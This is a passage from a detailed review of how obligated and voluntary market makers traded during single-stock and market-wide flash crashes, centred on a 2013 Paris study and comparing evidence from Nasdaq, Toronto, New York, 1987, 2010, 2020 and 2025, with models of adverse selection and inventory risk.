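Bellia and colleagues' minute-by-minute plot of the raw imbalances shows that bank market makers were selling throughout the late stage of the market-wide falls. The regression coefficient of −0.373 does not establish this on its own. The regression holds the price change constant, and bank market makers normally buy more when the price drops, so a negative coefficient could mean only that they bought less than usual for a drop of that size.

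The bank affiliates had no duty to quote, but like the banks' market makers, they bought in single-stock falls and sold in market-wide ones. In the late stage, they sold even more heavily than the market makers, relative to their usual trading. The switch from buying to selling may therefore reflect how banks in general traded on those two mornings, rather than the market-making agreement. This still counts against the agreement in one respect, because the duty to quote did not stop the banks' market makers from making the same switch.

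The regressions explain little of the variation in trading between ten-second intervals. For bank market makers, they explain about 6% of it in single-stock falls and 7% in market-wide ones (adjusted R²). For pure high-frequency market makers, they explain less than 1% in both. The coefficients describe an average tendency, so a group might have done the opposite in any given ten seconds.

### Waiting orders and market orders

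Bellia and colleagues repeated the regressions for passive trades, in which a group's waiting orders were filled, and for aggressive trades. They scaled each series separately, so the coefficients do not add up to the totals above.

When a single stock fell, the bank market makers' buying was almost all passive. They left their bids in the book and let sellers trade against them, as obligated market makers should. The passive coefficients were +0.346, +0.187 and +0.238 across the three stages, and none of the aggressive coefficients differed reliably from zero.

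The study's clearest evidence of obligated market makers selling into a fall comes from the late stage of market-wide falls. The bank market makers' coefficients in that stage were −0.309 for aggressive trades and −0.284 for passive ones. The banks were selling to traders who had posted bids, and they also sold more than they bought through their own waiting orders.

The pure high-frequency market makers behaved differently in that stage. They were net sellers through their waiting orders (−0.315) but net buyers through their market orders (+0.180), and their overall imbalance was close to neutral. They did little to help investors trying to sell through the book, but they did not join the rush to sell.

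In market-wide falls, bank market makers sold more in the late stage when banks' own-account traders (coefficient +0.20) and clients (+0.25) had sold more in the first two stages. Bellia and colleagues interpret this as market makers preying on earlier selling. But the same regression gives a coefficient of −0.64 on the market makers' own earlier trading, so those who had bought more at the start tended to sell more at the end. Firms unloading shares they had just bought would produce that result too. With 27 falls and six explanatory variables, the regression cannot show which explanation is right.

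A different statistical model, which follows each group's holdings through the day, gives similar results for the banks. As prices dropped, bank market makers added to their holdings more strongly than usual in single-stock falls but reduced them in market-wide falls. In this model, the pure high-frequency market makers also reduced their holdings as prices dropped in market-wide falls, which is somewhat stronger evidence than the main regressions provide that these firms changed their behaviour.

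### What buying cost, and what it earned

Bank market makers lost an average of €2,800 per single-stock fall, with a standard error of about €700. Banks' own-account traders, who had sold early, gained €2,239. Pure high-frequency market makers lost €164, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The exchange's rebates covered almost none of the banks' loss. Bellia and colleagues estimate that the bank market makers earned about €25 in rebates per fall and the pure high-frequency market makers about €30. Even if market makers had bought in every trade, through waiting bids, they would have earned only about €160, less than 6% of what the banks lost.

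The bank market makers could afford these losses, however. A loss of €2,800 in each of 121 single-stock falls comes to about €340,000, or about 6% of the €5.5 million that the researchers estimate the banks made in gross trading profit that year. They put the gross trading profit of the pure high-frequency market makers at €13.5 million. After fees and rebates, the estimates were €4.9 million for the banks and €11.6 million for the high-frequency firms. These profit estimates are for each group as a whole and assume that every firm met its targets and got the best rates.

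In market-wide falls, bank market makers lost €76 on average and pure high-frequency market makers lost €378 on average, but neither figure differs reliably from zero. The standard error for the banks is €960, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of nearly €2,000 to a gain of about €1,800.

But Bellia and colleagues also ran a regression of profits, which suggests substantial gains for both groups. The coefficients are +0.739 for bank market makers and +0.929 for pure high-frequency ones, both significant at the 5% level. The regression compares profits from before the fall to the end of the recovery with profits in the rest of the day, adjusting for returns, volume and spreads, so a group could roughly break even in euros and still do well by this measure. Both results indicate that bank market makers lost money in single-stock falls and avoided such losses in market-wide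 ones, but only the regression supports the claim that market makers profited when the whole market fell.

The slow traders who bought in their place seem to have lost money. In each market-wide fall, slow traders' clients lost an average of €3,165 and slow traders dealing for themselves lost €765, though both estimates are imprecise. Banks' own-account traders made €5,396.

### How far prices overshot

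The price should drop and stay down when informed traders sell, but drop too far and then bounce back when too few buyers are available. Bellia and colleagues distinguished these cases by comparing the price before each fall, at the low, and at the end of the recovery period.

| Average change | Single-stock falls | Market-wide falls |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting drop | 1.08% | 1.33% |
| Overshoot, later reversed | 0.33% | 0.78% |
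| Total drop to the low | 1.41% | 2.11% |

The price recovered 37% of the total drop after market-wide falls and 23% after single-stock falls. Most of the drop therefore lasted in both cases, which suggests that the early sellers were on average well informed. An investor who sold €100,000 of shares at the low of a market-wide fall would have received about €780 more by selling at the end of the recovery. After a single-stock fall, the difference was about €330.

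We would expect the larger overshoot if market makers stopped buying and began to sell. But they may not have caused it, because banks' own-account traders and affiliates were also selling, and the shocks behind the market-wide falls may have differed from those behind the single-stock falls.

### Heavy selling without a fall

Market makers may have been responding to how heavy the selling was rather than how many stocks were involved. To check, Bellia and colleagues looked for other times when selling was just as heavy. For each minute, they added up buy orders minus sell orders over periods of up to 30 minutes and kept the most negative total, adjusted for the time of day. They then took the most extreme 0.1% of minutes and compared those that coincided with a fall to those that did not.

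Slow traders had put far more money into buying when heavy selling did not lead to an extreme fall, and this was the biggest difference from the times when it did. In the extreme falls, slow traders were still the main buyers, but neither they nor the market makers had bought enough.

Obligated market makers bought on average in the 121 single-stock falls. But in other periods of very heavy selling, when no extreme fall followed, they were often selling too, especially the banks. This complicates the idea that they reliably support a single stock and withdraw only when the whole market falls. The test also suggests that whether heavy selling became an extreme fall depended less on them than on investors with no duty to quote.

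### Two mornings

The 27 market-wide falls are better thought of as two events, one on each of two mornings, so they are much weaker evidence than 27 separate events would be. According to the appendix, the 14 stocks that fell on April 17 all reached their lows within 32 seconds of each other, between 9:51:24 and 9:51:56 a.m. The 13 that fell on September 3 reached theirs within 21 seconds of each other, around 10:55 a.m.

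Bellia and colleagues say that they clustered their standard errors "at the stock and date level". Clustering accounts for the tendency of observations in the same group to move together, but it needs a reasonable number of groups. With only two dates, a coefficient would need a t-value beyond about ±12.7 to be significant at the 5% level, and the late-stage coefficient for bank market makers has a t-value of −2.29.

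The paper's significance levels fit a different reading, in which each stock on each day is its own cluster. That gives 27 clusters and a threshold of about 2.06, which the t-statistic of −2.29 exceeds in absolute value. But this reading treats 14 stocks that hit bottom within half a minute of each other as 14 independent observations. If one large bank had cut its risk across the whole French market each morning, each morning's decision would have appeared in the data up to 14 times.

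The stages don't line up well in time across stocks either. On April 17, the aerospace company Safran was already in the late stage of its fall by 9:45 a.m., when the energy company Engie had just entered its early stage. Seven of that day's 14 falls have recorded starts within ten seconds of 9:30, when the search for falls began, so those declines may have started earlier. The average "late stage" therefore combines different moments of the same market-wide drop.

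It is also unclear what set off the two falls. Bellia and colleagues link April 17 to new French austerity measures announced that morning. Business Recorder that day quoted a trader who instead blamed rumours of a downgrade to Germany's credit rating. Reuters' *Germany's DAX index hits four-month low taking traders in Frankfurt by surprise* (2013), also from that day, reported no obvious trigger but mentioned talk of a large automated sale by an investment bank and of a mistaken trade in the German index.

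Bellia and colleagues know of no significant news on September 3, but Russia announced that day that it had detected two missile launches in the Mediterranean, while investors were expecting American strikes on Syria. Gutterman's *Russia raises alarm over Israeli missile test in Mediterranean* reported that Israel later said it had been testing a missile-defence system with the United States. An analyst quoted in AFP's *European Stocks Slip As Russia Detects Missiles* described investors as "running for cover" and said the initial panic seemed to have settled. The Interpreter's *What kind of missiles were spotted by our missile defense system* (2013) recorded a sharp drop in European shares that soon began to reverse.

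The Paris falls and the missile report were close in time, though this does not prove that the report caused the falls. The falls ended at about 8:55 GMT, and Al Bawaba's *Russia detects 'two ballistic objects' fired towards Mediterranean* (2013), time-stamped 9:22 GMT, cites an earlier Russian agency report. If the missile report was the cause, some of the rebound may have come from traders deciding that the alarm was exaggerated. In that case, prices could have dropped and recovered even if every market maker had kept buying, and the 0.78% overshoot would be a poor measure of the harm done by their absence.

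### What the groups hide

The labels show an order's purpose but not which firm sent it. Suppose five banks are making markets in a stock, and one sells €10 million of shares while the other four buy €1 million each. As a group, they are net sellers of €6 million, even though four of the five bought. The study cannot distinguish this from a case in which all five sold. It also cannot show whether any firm broke its agreement, because heavy selling did not by itself breach the duty to quote.

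The study's results also changed between versions. A 2018 version, described in Laly's *HFTs and Flash Events* (2019), identified 65 crashes in the same 37 stocks and year, fewer than half the final number. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) concluded broadly that high-frequency traders consume liquidity in crashes "even when they are rewarded by the exchange to provide immediacy". The published paper is more favourable to market makers, finding that they helped in single-stock falls. These revisions show that the findings depend on which falls the researchers count.

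Finally, the data are from 2013, before the EU's current market-making rules took effect, and trading software has gone through several generations since. Bellia and colleagues expect their results to apply to other exchanges with order books, because high-frequency traders had a similar share of trading in Paris and the United States. This makes it plausible that market makers elsewhere faced the same pressures, but data from two mornings in Paris cannot show that they responded the same way.

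## Do other markets and crises show the same pattern?

Traders with no duty to quote mostly show the same pattern elsewhere. On Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009, high-frequency traders absorbed others' orders when one stock moved sharply, but added to the pressure when three or more moved together. The evidence on obligated market makers is thinner. In Toronto they kept trading on days when voluntary providers stayed away, and in New York their presence made trading cheaper, but neither finding comes from a sudden market-wide fall. The nearest parallel to Paris is October 1987, when New York's specialists bought early in the crash but many then stopped.

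### High-frequency traders on Nasdaq

In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) studied 26 firms that Nasdaq had classed as high-frequency traders because they traded often, held small positions and ended the day with almost none. None of the firms was obliged to steady prices. Sokolov, a co-author, reproduces the accepted version of the paper in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

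The researchers divided two years of trading in 40 large stocks into 45.2 million ten-second intervals. They wanted to separate a stock's own movement from the market's. For each stock, they used the previous day's prices to estimate how it usually moved with a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and then calculated:

unexplained return = stock's return − (a + b × fund's return)

Here b measures how strongly the stock follows the fund, and a is the stock's average return when the fund doesn't move. An interval counted as an extreme price movement if its unexplained return was among the largest 0.1% in either direction. This gave 45,200 movements, which averaged 0.48% in ten seconds, about 17 times the size of an ordinary ten-second change. Rises were about as common as falls and the firms behaved similarly in both, so the researchers pooled them.

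In an average movement, the firms' market orders added 2,296 shares of trading in the direction of the price and their waiting orders absorbed 2,539, so the firms traded a net 243 shares against the movement. That average combines two opposite kinds of behaviour.

| Stocks moving sharply in the same ten seconds | Number of movements | Firms' net trading per stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | 1,295 shares against the price |
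| 2 | 7,326 | 55 against (not reliably different from zero) |
| 3 | 4,353 | 389 with the price |
| 5 | 2,210 | 288 with |
| 10 | 690 | 796 with |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | 1,684 with |

Across all movements involving at least two stocks, the firms added a net 549 shares per stock to the pressure. They had switched from trading against the pressure to adding to it by the time three stocks were moving. In Paris, Bellia and colleagues still counted a movement in three stocks as a single-stock event.

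The Nasdaq sample has far more episodes than the two Paris mornings. Its 25,798 simultaneous movements come from about 7,400 separate ten-second intervals, but 11 or more stocks moved at once in at most 325 of those intervals. Two thirds of all extreme movements happened between September and November 2008, so much of the evidence still comes from one financial crisis.

Larger movements did not make the firms withdraw. They absorbed a net 116 shares in the smallest quarter of movements and 546 in the largest. Single-stock and simultaneous movements were also about the same size, at 0.49% and 0.47%. But the firms' risk rose with the number of stocks involved. Brogaard and colleagues estimated that an unusually bad market move over the next ten seconds would cost the firms $936 when one stock was moving sharply and more than $5,000 when over ten were.

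The firms also absorbed fewer shares as extreme movements repeated. When a stock had several in the same direction in one day, they absorbed 717 shares in the first and 315 in the fourth. From the fifth to the tenth, their net trading was not reliably different from zero, and from the eleventh onwards they traded slightly in the same direction as the price. This matters for the comparison with Paris, where falls lasted minutes rather than seconds.

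The 549 shares the firms added were about 5% of the volume traded in an average simultaneous movement, so it would exaggerate to say they fled. High-frequency traders also tend to trade in the direction of the price on ordinary days. Sokolov's regression allows for this, along with volume and the spread. After these adjustments, the firms' trading with the price was 1.44 standard deviations below normal in single-stock movements and 0.31 below normal in simultaneous ones. They were therefore more helpful than normal in both cases, but only a little more when several stocks moved together.

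Nasdaq handled 30% to 40% of trading in these stocks, so the firms might have been doing the opposite on other exchanges. Brogaard and colleagues could not rule this out, but they thought it unlikely because supplying liquidity was no more attractive on Nasdaq than elsewhere. The data also combine all 26 firms, as the Paris data combine the banks, so a few large firms could account for the switch.

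### Disagreement about voluntary providers

Researchers dispute one half of the pattern, that voluntary traders help when a single stock falls. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied much faster crashes in 74 large, medium and small Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010. They found that in extreme movements lasting 1.5 seconds, high-frequency traders made the crash significantly worse, while slower traders helped the market withstand it.

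The shorter window may not be the whole explanation. Brogaard and colleagues repeated their main analysis with intervals of one second, five seconds, 30 seconds and a minute, and got similar results. They left out medium and small companies because these traded too rarely, and this choice of stocks could also matter. Desagre and colleagues call the behaviour of high-frequency traders around these crashes "ambiguous".

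Algorithmic traders also supplied less liquidity during longer periods of stress. *Man vs. Machine*, by Raman, Robe and Yadav, compares them with human traders in abnormally stressful periods. The algorithmic traders cut back their trading, posted fewer new orders for others to trade against, priced those orders less competitively and charged much more for supplying liquidity. A draft of the study (Raman, 2015) adds that these withdrawals tended to spread to related stocks. If so, trouble in one stock can leave fewer buyers for others that were not already falling.

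In a separate essay using Canadian and US data, however, Sokolov finds that liquidity providers usually have more reason to stay than to leave during sharp price movements within the day. They have reason to leave because their capital is limited and the traders on the other side may know more, but they have reason to stay because prices often rebound.

These studies probably disagree partly because they define stress differently. A trader can sensibly buy a stock that has dropped for ten seconds and still cut back over an afternoon of heavy selling. None of the other three studies contradicts the contrast that Brogaard and colleagues found between one moving stock and many, but they suggest that voluntary traders may not always support a single stock.

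### Toronto's designated market makers

On the Toronto Stock Exchange, obligated ("designated") and voluntary market makers can be compared in the same stock. Using the exchange's records, Anand and Venkataraman (2016), in *Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making*, found that market makers "scale back in unison" when conditions are poor, both within a stock and across stocks. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making* (2012), the designated market maker reduces the resulting loss of liquidity in both large and small stocks.

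*Should Exchanges impose Market Maker obligations?* (Anand and Venkataraman, 2013), a draft of the paper under an earlier title, covered 1,286 stocks over 245 days in 2006. The exchange gave each stock one designated market maker, which had to quote both buy and sell prices, keep the spread within a maximum set for that stock, moderate price swings and fill orders up to a guaranteed size. In return, the market maker paid lower fees and could take 40% of incoming orders, up to the guaranteed size, ahead of others in the queue.

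The exchange's records did not label voluntary market makers, so Anand and Venkataraman identified them by how they traded. They built a statistical model of designated market makers' trading, including how often they switched between owning and owing shares, how much they held overnight, and how many of their trades came from waiting orders. They then applied the model to every other account and treated the tenth that looked most like market makers as the voluntary ones.

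The voluntary group was much more selective about when to trade. The table shows how often at least some of its members were active in a stock.

| Stocks | Busiest fifth of days | Quietest fifth of days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 28% |
| Largest companies | 83% | 75% |
| Smallest companies | 22% | 4% |

Holding inventory is riskier on quiet days because buyers take longer to appear. Designated market makers were still active in the smallest stocks on more than 70% of the quietest days. On those days, they took part in one in four trades and supplied liquidity in 88% of their own trades.

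Contrary to regulators' fears, voluntary market makers were more active when prices were volatile. They were active on 42% of the most volatile days and 31% of the calmest. As on Nasdaq, large price changes alone did not make them withdraw. They were less likely to trade after a day of one-sided buying or selling, and after a month in which the stock or the whole market had fallen.

Designated market makers stayed in the market on days that a firm free to choose would have skipped. Across all stocks, they earned about $245 per stock per day when voluntary market makers were active ($19 million over 77,400 stock-days) and $89 when they were not ($11 million over 123,136 stock-days). The largest position that a designated market maker held during the day was also five to ten times bigger when the voluntary ones were absent. These figures count against the possibility that voluntary market makers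 stayed away for unrelated reasons and left the designated ones with less competition and easy profits.

It also bought when the stock fell during the day and sold when the stock rose. By the close, its position had moved against the price change by 0.12% of the stock's monthly volume on days when voluntary market makers were absent, and by 0.03% on days when they were present. This resembles what the Paris banks did when a single stock fell.

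The Toronto sample shows that obligated firms stay active on unattractive days, but it can't show whether they stay through a sudden fall in the whole market, which is the other half of the Paris pattern. Anand and Venkataraman say that 2006 included nothing like the crash of May 2010, and they excluded the 1% of stock-days with the largest price changes (12% or more). They also measured activity by the day, so a designated market maker that abandoned a stock for its worst 15 minutes would still count as active.

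### What happens when designated market makers disappear

In Toronto, market makers chose whether to trade, so their behaviour was hard to separate from market conditions. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, studied two trading halts that left market makers no choice. During the week of July 6, 2015, unrelated technical faults halted two US exchanges while all the others stayed open. Liquidity did not change when one halt removed voluntary liquidity providers, but it deteriorated across the market, including on the open exchanges, when the other removed designated market makers.

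The second halt, on NYSE on July 8, lasted three hours and 38 minutes. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) can be used to compare companies listed on NYSE, which lost their designated market makers, with companies listed on Nasdaq, which had none. The figures are averages across stocks from shortly before and shortly after the halt began.

| Measure | NYSE-listed stocks | Nasdaq-listed stocks |
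|---|---|---|
| Spread | 18.3 to 26.9 basis points (up 47%) | 117 to 119 basis points (up 1.7%) |
| Value of shares waiting at the best prices | $87,659 to $69,712 (down 20%) | $38,368 to $37,120 (down 3%) |

A trader who sells immediately gives up about half the spread. On a $100,000 sale of an average NYSE-listed stock, that cost rose from about $92 to $135. Nasdaq-listed companies tend to be smaller, which explains their much wider spreads. Among large companies, the spread rose by 33% for NYSE-listed stocks and 8% for Nasdaq-listed ones.

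The halt widened spreads most for small NYSE-listed companies, by 51%, but other exchanges replaced the missing shares at the best prices. For large companies, spreads widened less, but the number of shares on offer dropped sharply.

However, along with the designated market makers, the halt shut out the voluntary traders who posted orders on NYSE, the floor brokers and the exchange's whole order book. The comparison with the other outage is meant to account for this, because that exchange had no designated market makers. But NYSE was an unusually important venue. The SEC calculated that in the first seven months of 2015, NYSE was the only exchange showing the best price for 7% to 11% of the day, a larger share than any other exchange had. Losing it might have widened spreads even if no firm there had had market-making duties.

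Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2018), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, avoid that problem by comparing stocks on the same exchange. New York's designated market makers must spend more time at the best price in stocks that trade fewer than a million shares a day. A stock that trades 990,000 shares a day is much like one that trades 1,010,000, but its market maker has a stricter duty. Bessembinder and colleagues found that traders' actual costs, measured by the gap between the price they got and the midpoint of the quotes, were about 0.87 basis points, or roughly 10%, lower on the stricter side. For an average company near the threshold, this saved investors about $817,000 a year. The number of shares available rose by only about 1%.

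The outages and the volume threshold don't show how obligated firms behave in a market-wide fall. Trading volume on the day of the NYSE halt was within its normal range for 2015, and Bessembinder and colleagues compared typical costs on either side of the threshold. Their findings do show that designated market makers are worth having, even with modest duties.

The NYSE halt also gives some idea of how much harm a collective withdrawal would do, because the designated market makers left every stock at once. It probably understates the harm. Voluntary traders on other exchanges were free to fill the gap on July 8, but the Nasdaq evidence suggests they would add to the selling if prices were falling everywhere.

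### October 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by 22.6%. New York's specialists had a duty to keep trading orderly, with no daily allowance of time away like the one in Paris. Nicholas Brady's presidential task force on the crash found that the specialists as a group traded against the fall for much of the day, at significant cost to themselves. But from the last hours of October 19 through October 20, a substantial number did little to counter the selling, and some had no buying power left.

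The specialists therefore did more than the Paris banks, which did not buy even in the early stages of the two market-wide falls. But the specialists stopped supporting the market while others still needed them to. The task force also found that some specialists kept buying for longer than others. The Paris data do not show such differences between individual banks.

Specialists also responded to losses in less dramatic periods. Anand and Venkataraman cite studies by Hameed, Kang and Viswanathan and by Comerton-Forde and colleagues, which found that specialists were less willing to supply liquidity after losing money in a downturn on the shares they held. In Toronto, voluntary market makers were more sensitive to past falls than those with obligations. A duty seems to weaken this response without removing it.

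### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share indices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss about 15 minutes later. The selling was heaviest in futures on the S&P 500, where a single investor had started a programme to sell 75,000 contracts. High-frequency traders in that market had no duty to buy.

Accounts differ on whether the high-frequency traders withdrew. Brogaard and colleagues cite an earlier version of a study by Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun as showing that they did, but the version published in 2017 concludes that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because high-frequency traders normally buy a little, hold it briefly and sell it on. An inquiry by the two main US market regulators found that they built up about 3,300 contracts early in the fall, then sold about 2,000 of them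 in three minutes as prices dropped. The selling programme was so much larger than anything they would hold that they could follow their usual strategy throughout and still become sellers at the worst time.

Obligated firms did little better in individual shares. Registered market makers could still post stub quotes, which are priced far from the market, and on May 6 investors traded against some of them. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

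### March 2020

After the pandemic crash, the two largest US exchanges resumed an argument about whether designated market makers steady prices. NYSE promotes its designated market makers as firms that step in on volatile days to absorb imbalances. Mackintosh (2020), then chief economist of Nasdaq, which competes with NYSE for listings and trading, disputed this in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* He noted that most orders sent specifically to NYSE's designated market makers and floor brokers arrive around the opening and closing auctions, so if the market makers steadied prices, NYSE-listed stocks should be calmer at those times. Each exchange has a commercial interest in its answer. Volatility is also an indirect test, because the two exchanges list different kinds of company and a stock can be volatile while its market maker is buying as much as it can.

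There is better evidence about the closing auction, because NYSE shut its trading floor in late March 2020. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that NYSE's closing auctions had been significantly worse than Nasdaq's but improved while the floor was shut, with more reliable information beforehand and more efficient closing prices. They trace the earlier problem to floor brokers, who had almost exclusive access to the auction in its last ten minutes. Brokers act for customers and have no duty to buy, so the result weakens the case for a trading floor but shows little about whether designated market makers stayed.

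Investors around the world also sold US government bonds (Treasuries) that month to raise cash. The primary dealers in this market, mostly large banks, must bid at government auctions and trade with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when it needs them to. They could meet these duties without keeping a narrow spread for every investor who wanted to sell. Spreads widened and the amounts on offer shrank, which made it hard for investors to sell, even though dealers were handling very large volumes. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about a month to restore order.

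### The falls of 2025

In the two trading days after President Trump announced new tariffs on April 2, 2025, the S&P 500 fell by more than 10%. Michael Fleming of the New York Fed found that liquidity in Treasuries worsened abruptly after the announcement and later recovered. His measures describe the whole market, so we can't tell from them whether firms with market-making duties behaved better than those without.

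Crypto trading is closer to a market without obligations. Exchanges and token issuers sign private agreements with market makers, but few public rules require anyone to keep quoting. On October 10, 2025, another tariff threat set off a steep fall across most cryptocurrencies. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of traders' leveraged positions within a day. Order books thinned out as prices dropped, and voluntary market makers did not absorb the selling. The missing duties don't explain all of this, because crypto traders use far more borrowed money than most investors in shares, and each forced sale pushed prices closer to the level that would trigger the next.

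### The evidence side by side

The table groups the cases by duty and by kind of stress. Among the cases of obligated firms in market-wide stress, only Paris allows a trade-by-trade comparison with single-stock falls, and the others are all crises.

| Setting | Duty | Kind of stress | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 2008–09, high-frequency traders | None | One stock moving sharply | Absorbed a net 1,296 shares |
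| Nasdaq, 2008–10, high-frequency traders | None | Crashes of 1.5 seconds | Made them worse |
| Toronto, 2006, voluntary market makers | None | Quiet or one-sided trading | Stayed away more often, and together |
| Nasdaq, 2008–09, high-frequency traders | None | Two or more stocks moving sharply | Added a net 549 shares per stock to the pressure |
| S&P 500 futures, May 2010, high-frequency traders | None | Market-wide fall | Bought a little, then sold much of it |
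| Crypto, October 2025 | Few public duties | Market-wide fall | Order books thinned out |
| Paris, 2013, bank market makers | Quotes for 95% of the session | One stock falling | Bought throughout |
| Toronto, 2006, designated market makers | Quotes on both sides within a maximum spread | Quiet or one-sided trading | Kept trading and took larger positions |
| New York, July 2015, designated market makers | Orderly trading and minimum time at the best price | None; an outage removed them | Spreads rose 47% in their absence |
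| Paris, 2013, bank market makers | Quotes for 95% of the session | Market-wide falls on two mornings | Did not buy early, and sold late |
| New York, October 1987, specialists | Orderly trading | Market-wide crash | Bought at first, then many stopped |
| US shares, May 2010, registered market makers | Quotes on both sides, at any price | Market-wide fall | Some left only stub quotes |
| US Treasuries, March 2020, primary dealers | Bids at auctions and trading with the New York Fed | Market-wide selling | Traded heavily, at wider spreads |

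## Why stay for one falling stock and leave when many fall?

Market makers probably withdraw when the whole market falls because the risks of holding many falling stocks add up, and a firm has to bear them all from one pool of capital. Fear of better-informed sellers may also contribute. This fear can't be the whole reason, because the Paris banks kept buying from well-informed sellers when a single stock fell. The Paris evidence also fits poorly with the ideas that market makers wait for lower prices before buying, or that they sell to buy back more cheaply.

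### What other falling stocks reveal about a seller

A market maker rarely knows why someone is selling, but it can estimate how likely each reason is. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1985. In it, competition forces a market maker to set its bid at the stock's expected value, given that someone has just chosen to sell.

Suppose a stock is worth $98 if bad news has arrived and $100 if it hasn't. If it has, 30% of traders know and sell. Everyone else is as likely to buy as to sell. The chance that the next order is a sale is therefore 65% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50) if there is bad news and 50% if there isn't.

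The market maker starts by putting the probability of bad news at 10%. If the next order is a sale, Bayes' rule raises that probability:

P(bad news | sale) = (0.10 × 0.65) / (0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 12.6%

The break-even bid is $100 − 0.126 × $2, or $99.75.

Now suppose that 13 other stocks begin to fall before anyone trades this one. Assume that so many simultaneous falls are nine times as likely when bad news has hit this stock as when it hasn't. The odds of bad news then rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%.

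| | Other stocks steady | 13 other stocks falling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of bad news before the next order | 10% | 50% |
| Probability that the next seller is informed | 6% | 26% |
| Break-even bid | $99.75 | $98.87 |
| Break-even ask | $99.86 | $99.18 |
| Spread | $0.11 | $0.31 |

A firm that left its bid at $99.75 would now lose an average of 88 cents a share when the next trader sells to it. The firm also has a reason to sell, because the stock is worth $99.00 on average before the next order arrives. It can expect to gain 75 cents on every share it sells to any slower traders still bidding $99.75.

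All this depends on the assumed factor of nine, and simultaneous falls could instead be more likely without bad news than with it. A pension fund that needs cash may sell every share in an index without knowing anything about the companies. If such sales usually caused simultaneous falls, making them three times as likely without bad news as with it, the probability of bad news would drop to 3.6% and the market maker should raise its bid to $99.91. Adverse selection predicts withdrawal only if market makers believe that news usually drives market-wide selling.

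A firm that makes markets in hundreds of stocks can expect to lose to informed sellers in a few of them on any day, and it can cover those losses with the spreads it earns in the rest. Drechsler, Moreira and Savov show in *Liquidity and Volatility* that liquidity providers lose when volatility jumps across the whole market. When a firm is losing in all its stocks at once, the spreads it earns in some do little to cover its losses in others.

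### Fourteen holdings that move together

A market maker can lose money on shares it bought from people who knew nothing. In 2008, Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published a widely used formula for how this risk should affect its quotes. They calculate a reservation price, at which the firm would be equally happy to keep its current position or to hold one share more. For a single stock it is:

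r = s − γ(T − t)σ²q

The version for several stocks is:

r_i = s_i − γ(T − t) Σ_j σ_ij q_j

The symbols mean:

- r_i is the reservation price of stock i, and s_i is the midpoint between its bid and ask in the market;
- γ is the firm's aversion to risk;
- T − t is the time left until the firm values its holdings for the last time, for example at the close;
- q_j is the number of shares of stock j that the firm holds, which is negative if it owes shares;
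- σ_ij is the covariance between the price changes of stocks i and j per unit of time. It equals ρ_ij σ_i σ_j, where σ_i and σ_j are the two volatilities and ρ_ij is the correlation. When i and j are the same stock, it is the variance, σ_i².

The firm places its bid and ask around r_i, so a larger sum lowers both. Suppose it holds q shares in each of 14 stocks, the number that fell together in Paris on April 17, 2013. If they all have volatility σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the sum for each stock is:

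σ²q + 13ρσ²q = σ²q × (1 + 13ρ)

With one stock, the sum is σ²q. With 14 stocks, the price reduction is 3.6 times as large if the correlation is 0.2, and 11.4 times as large if it is 0.8.

In the order book from the first section, the midpoint was $100.01 and the best bid was $100.00. If the single-stock reduction is one cent, the firm's reservation price equals the best bid, so it has no reason to sell. At a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is 11.4 cents and the reservation price is $99.896. The firm would gain by selling to any bid in that book, even the lowest at $99.90. It would stop before selling everything, because each sale reduces its holdings and raises its reservation price.

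Inventory risk can therefore explain why market makers sell into the fall as well as lower their bids, even if nobody has private information. If inventory risk is the cause, the firms holding the most shares should sell the most, and a firm that owes shares should want to buy. A learned agent whose reward penalises risk would have the same incentives.

A firm can hedge against a market-wide fall by selling index futures, which offset its stock holdings best when stocks move closely together. But futures also become expensive to trade when everyone wants to sell them. Whoever buys the futures may also offset them by selling shares, which passes the selling pressure back to the stock market.

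Kozhan, Raman and Yadav, in *Correlated Portfolio Inventory Risk of Liquidity Providers*, tested whether traders manage risk across stocks by following the accounts of voluntary liquidity providers in the 50 main stocks of India's National Stock Exchange from April to June 2006. Providers who held too much in related stocks were more likely to place sell orders than buy orders in a given stock. The effect was strongest when holdings were large, when returns were volatile and when providers had suffered unusual losses.

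A one-standard-deviation rise in providers' related holdings also lowered a stock's return by 5.4 basis points, almost twice the average spread. When providers' combined holdings were one standard deviation larger, the odds of an extreme price movement in the next period were 14 times as high. Extreme movements were less likely when some providers held a lot and others little, presumably because those with little still had room to buy.

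None of these traders had a duty to quote. Kozhan and colleagues contrast them with London's dealers before 1997, who did have that duty and whom Naik and Yadav had studied. Those dealers' firms, taken as a whole, appeared to ignore their risks in related stocks. The duty to quote each stock may have been one reason, but the dealers also traded by telephone and could not easily share up-to-date positions within the firm. Electronic market makers can add up their holdings continuously, so they no longer face one of the practical obstacles to leaving many stocks at once.

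The Nasdaq evidence for this mechanism is weaker than it looks. Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' risk rose steeply with the number of stocks moving, and suggested that risk controls made the firms switch from trading against price moves to trading with them. But as Sokolov explains, the researchers could not see the firms' existing holdings, so they calculated risk from what the firms bought and sold during the same ten seconds. When many stocks moved, the firms were on balance trading with the price, so part of the measured risk came from the switch and can't explain it.

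### Limits on the whole firm

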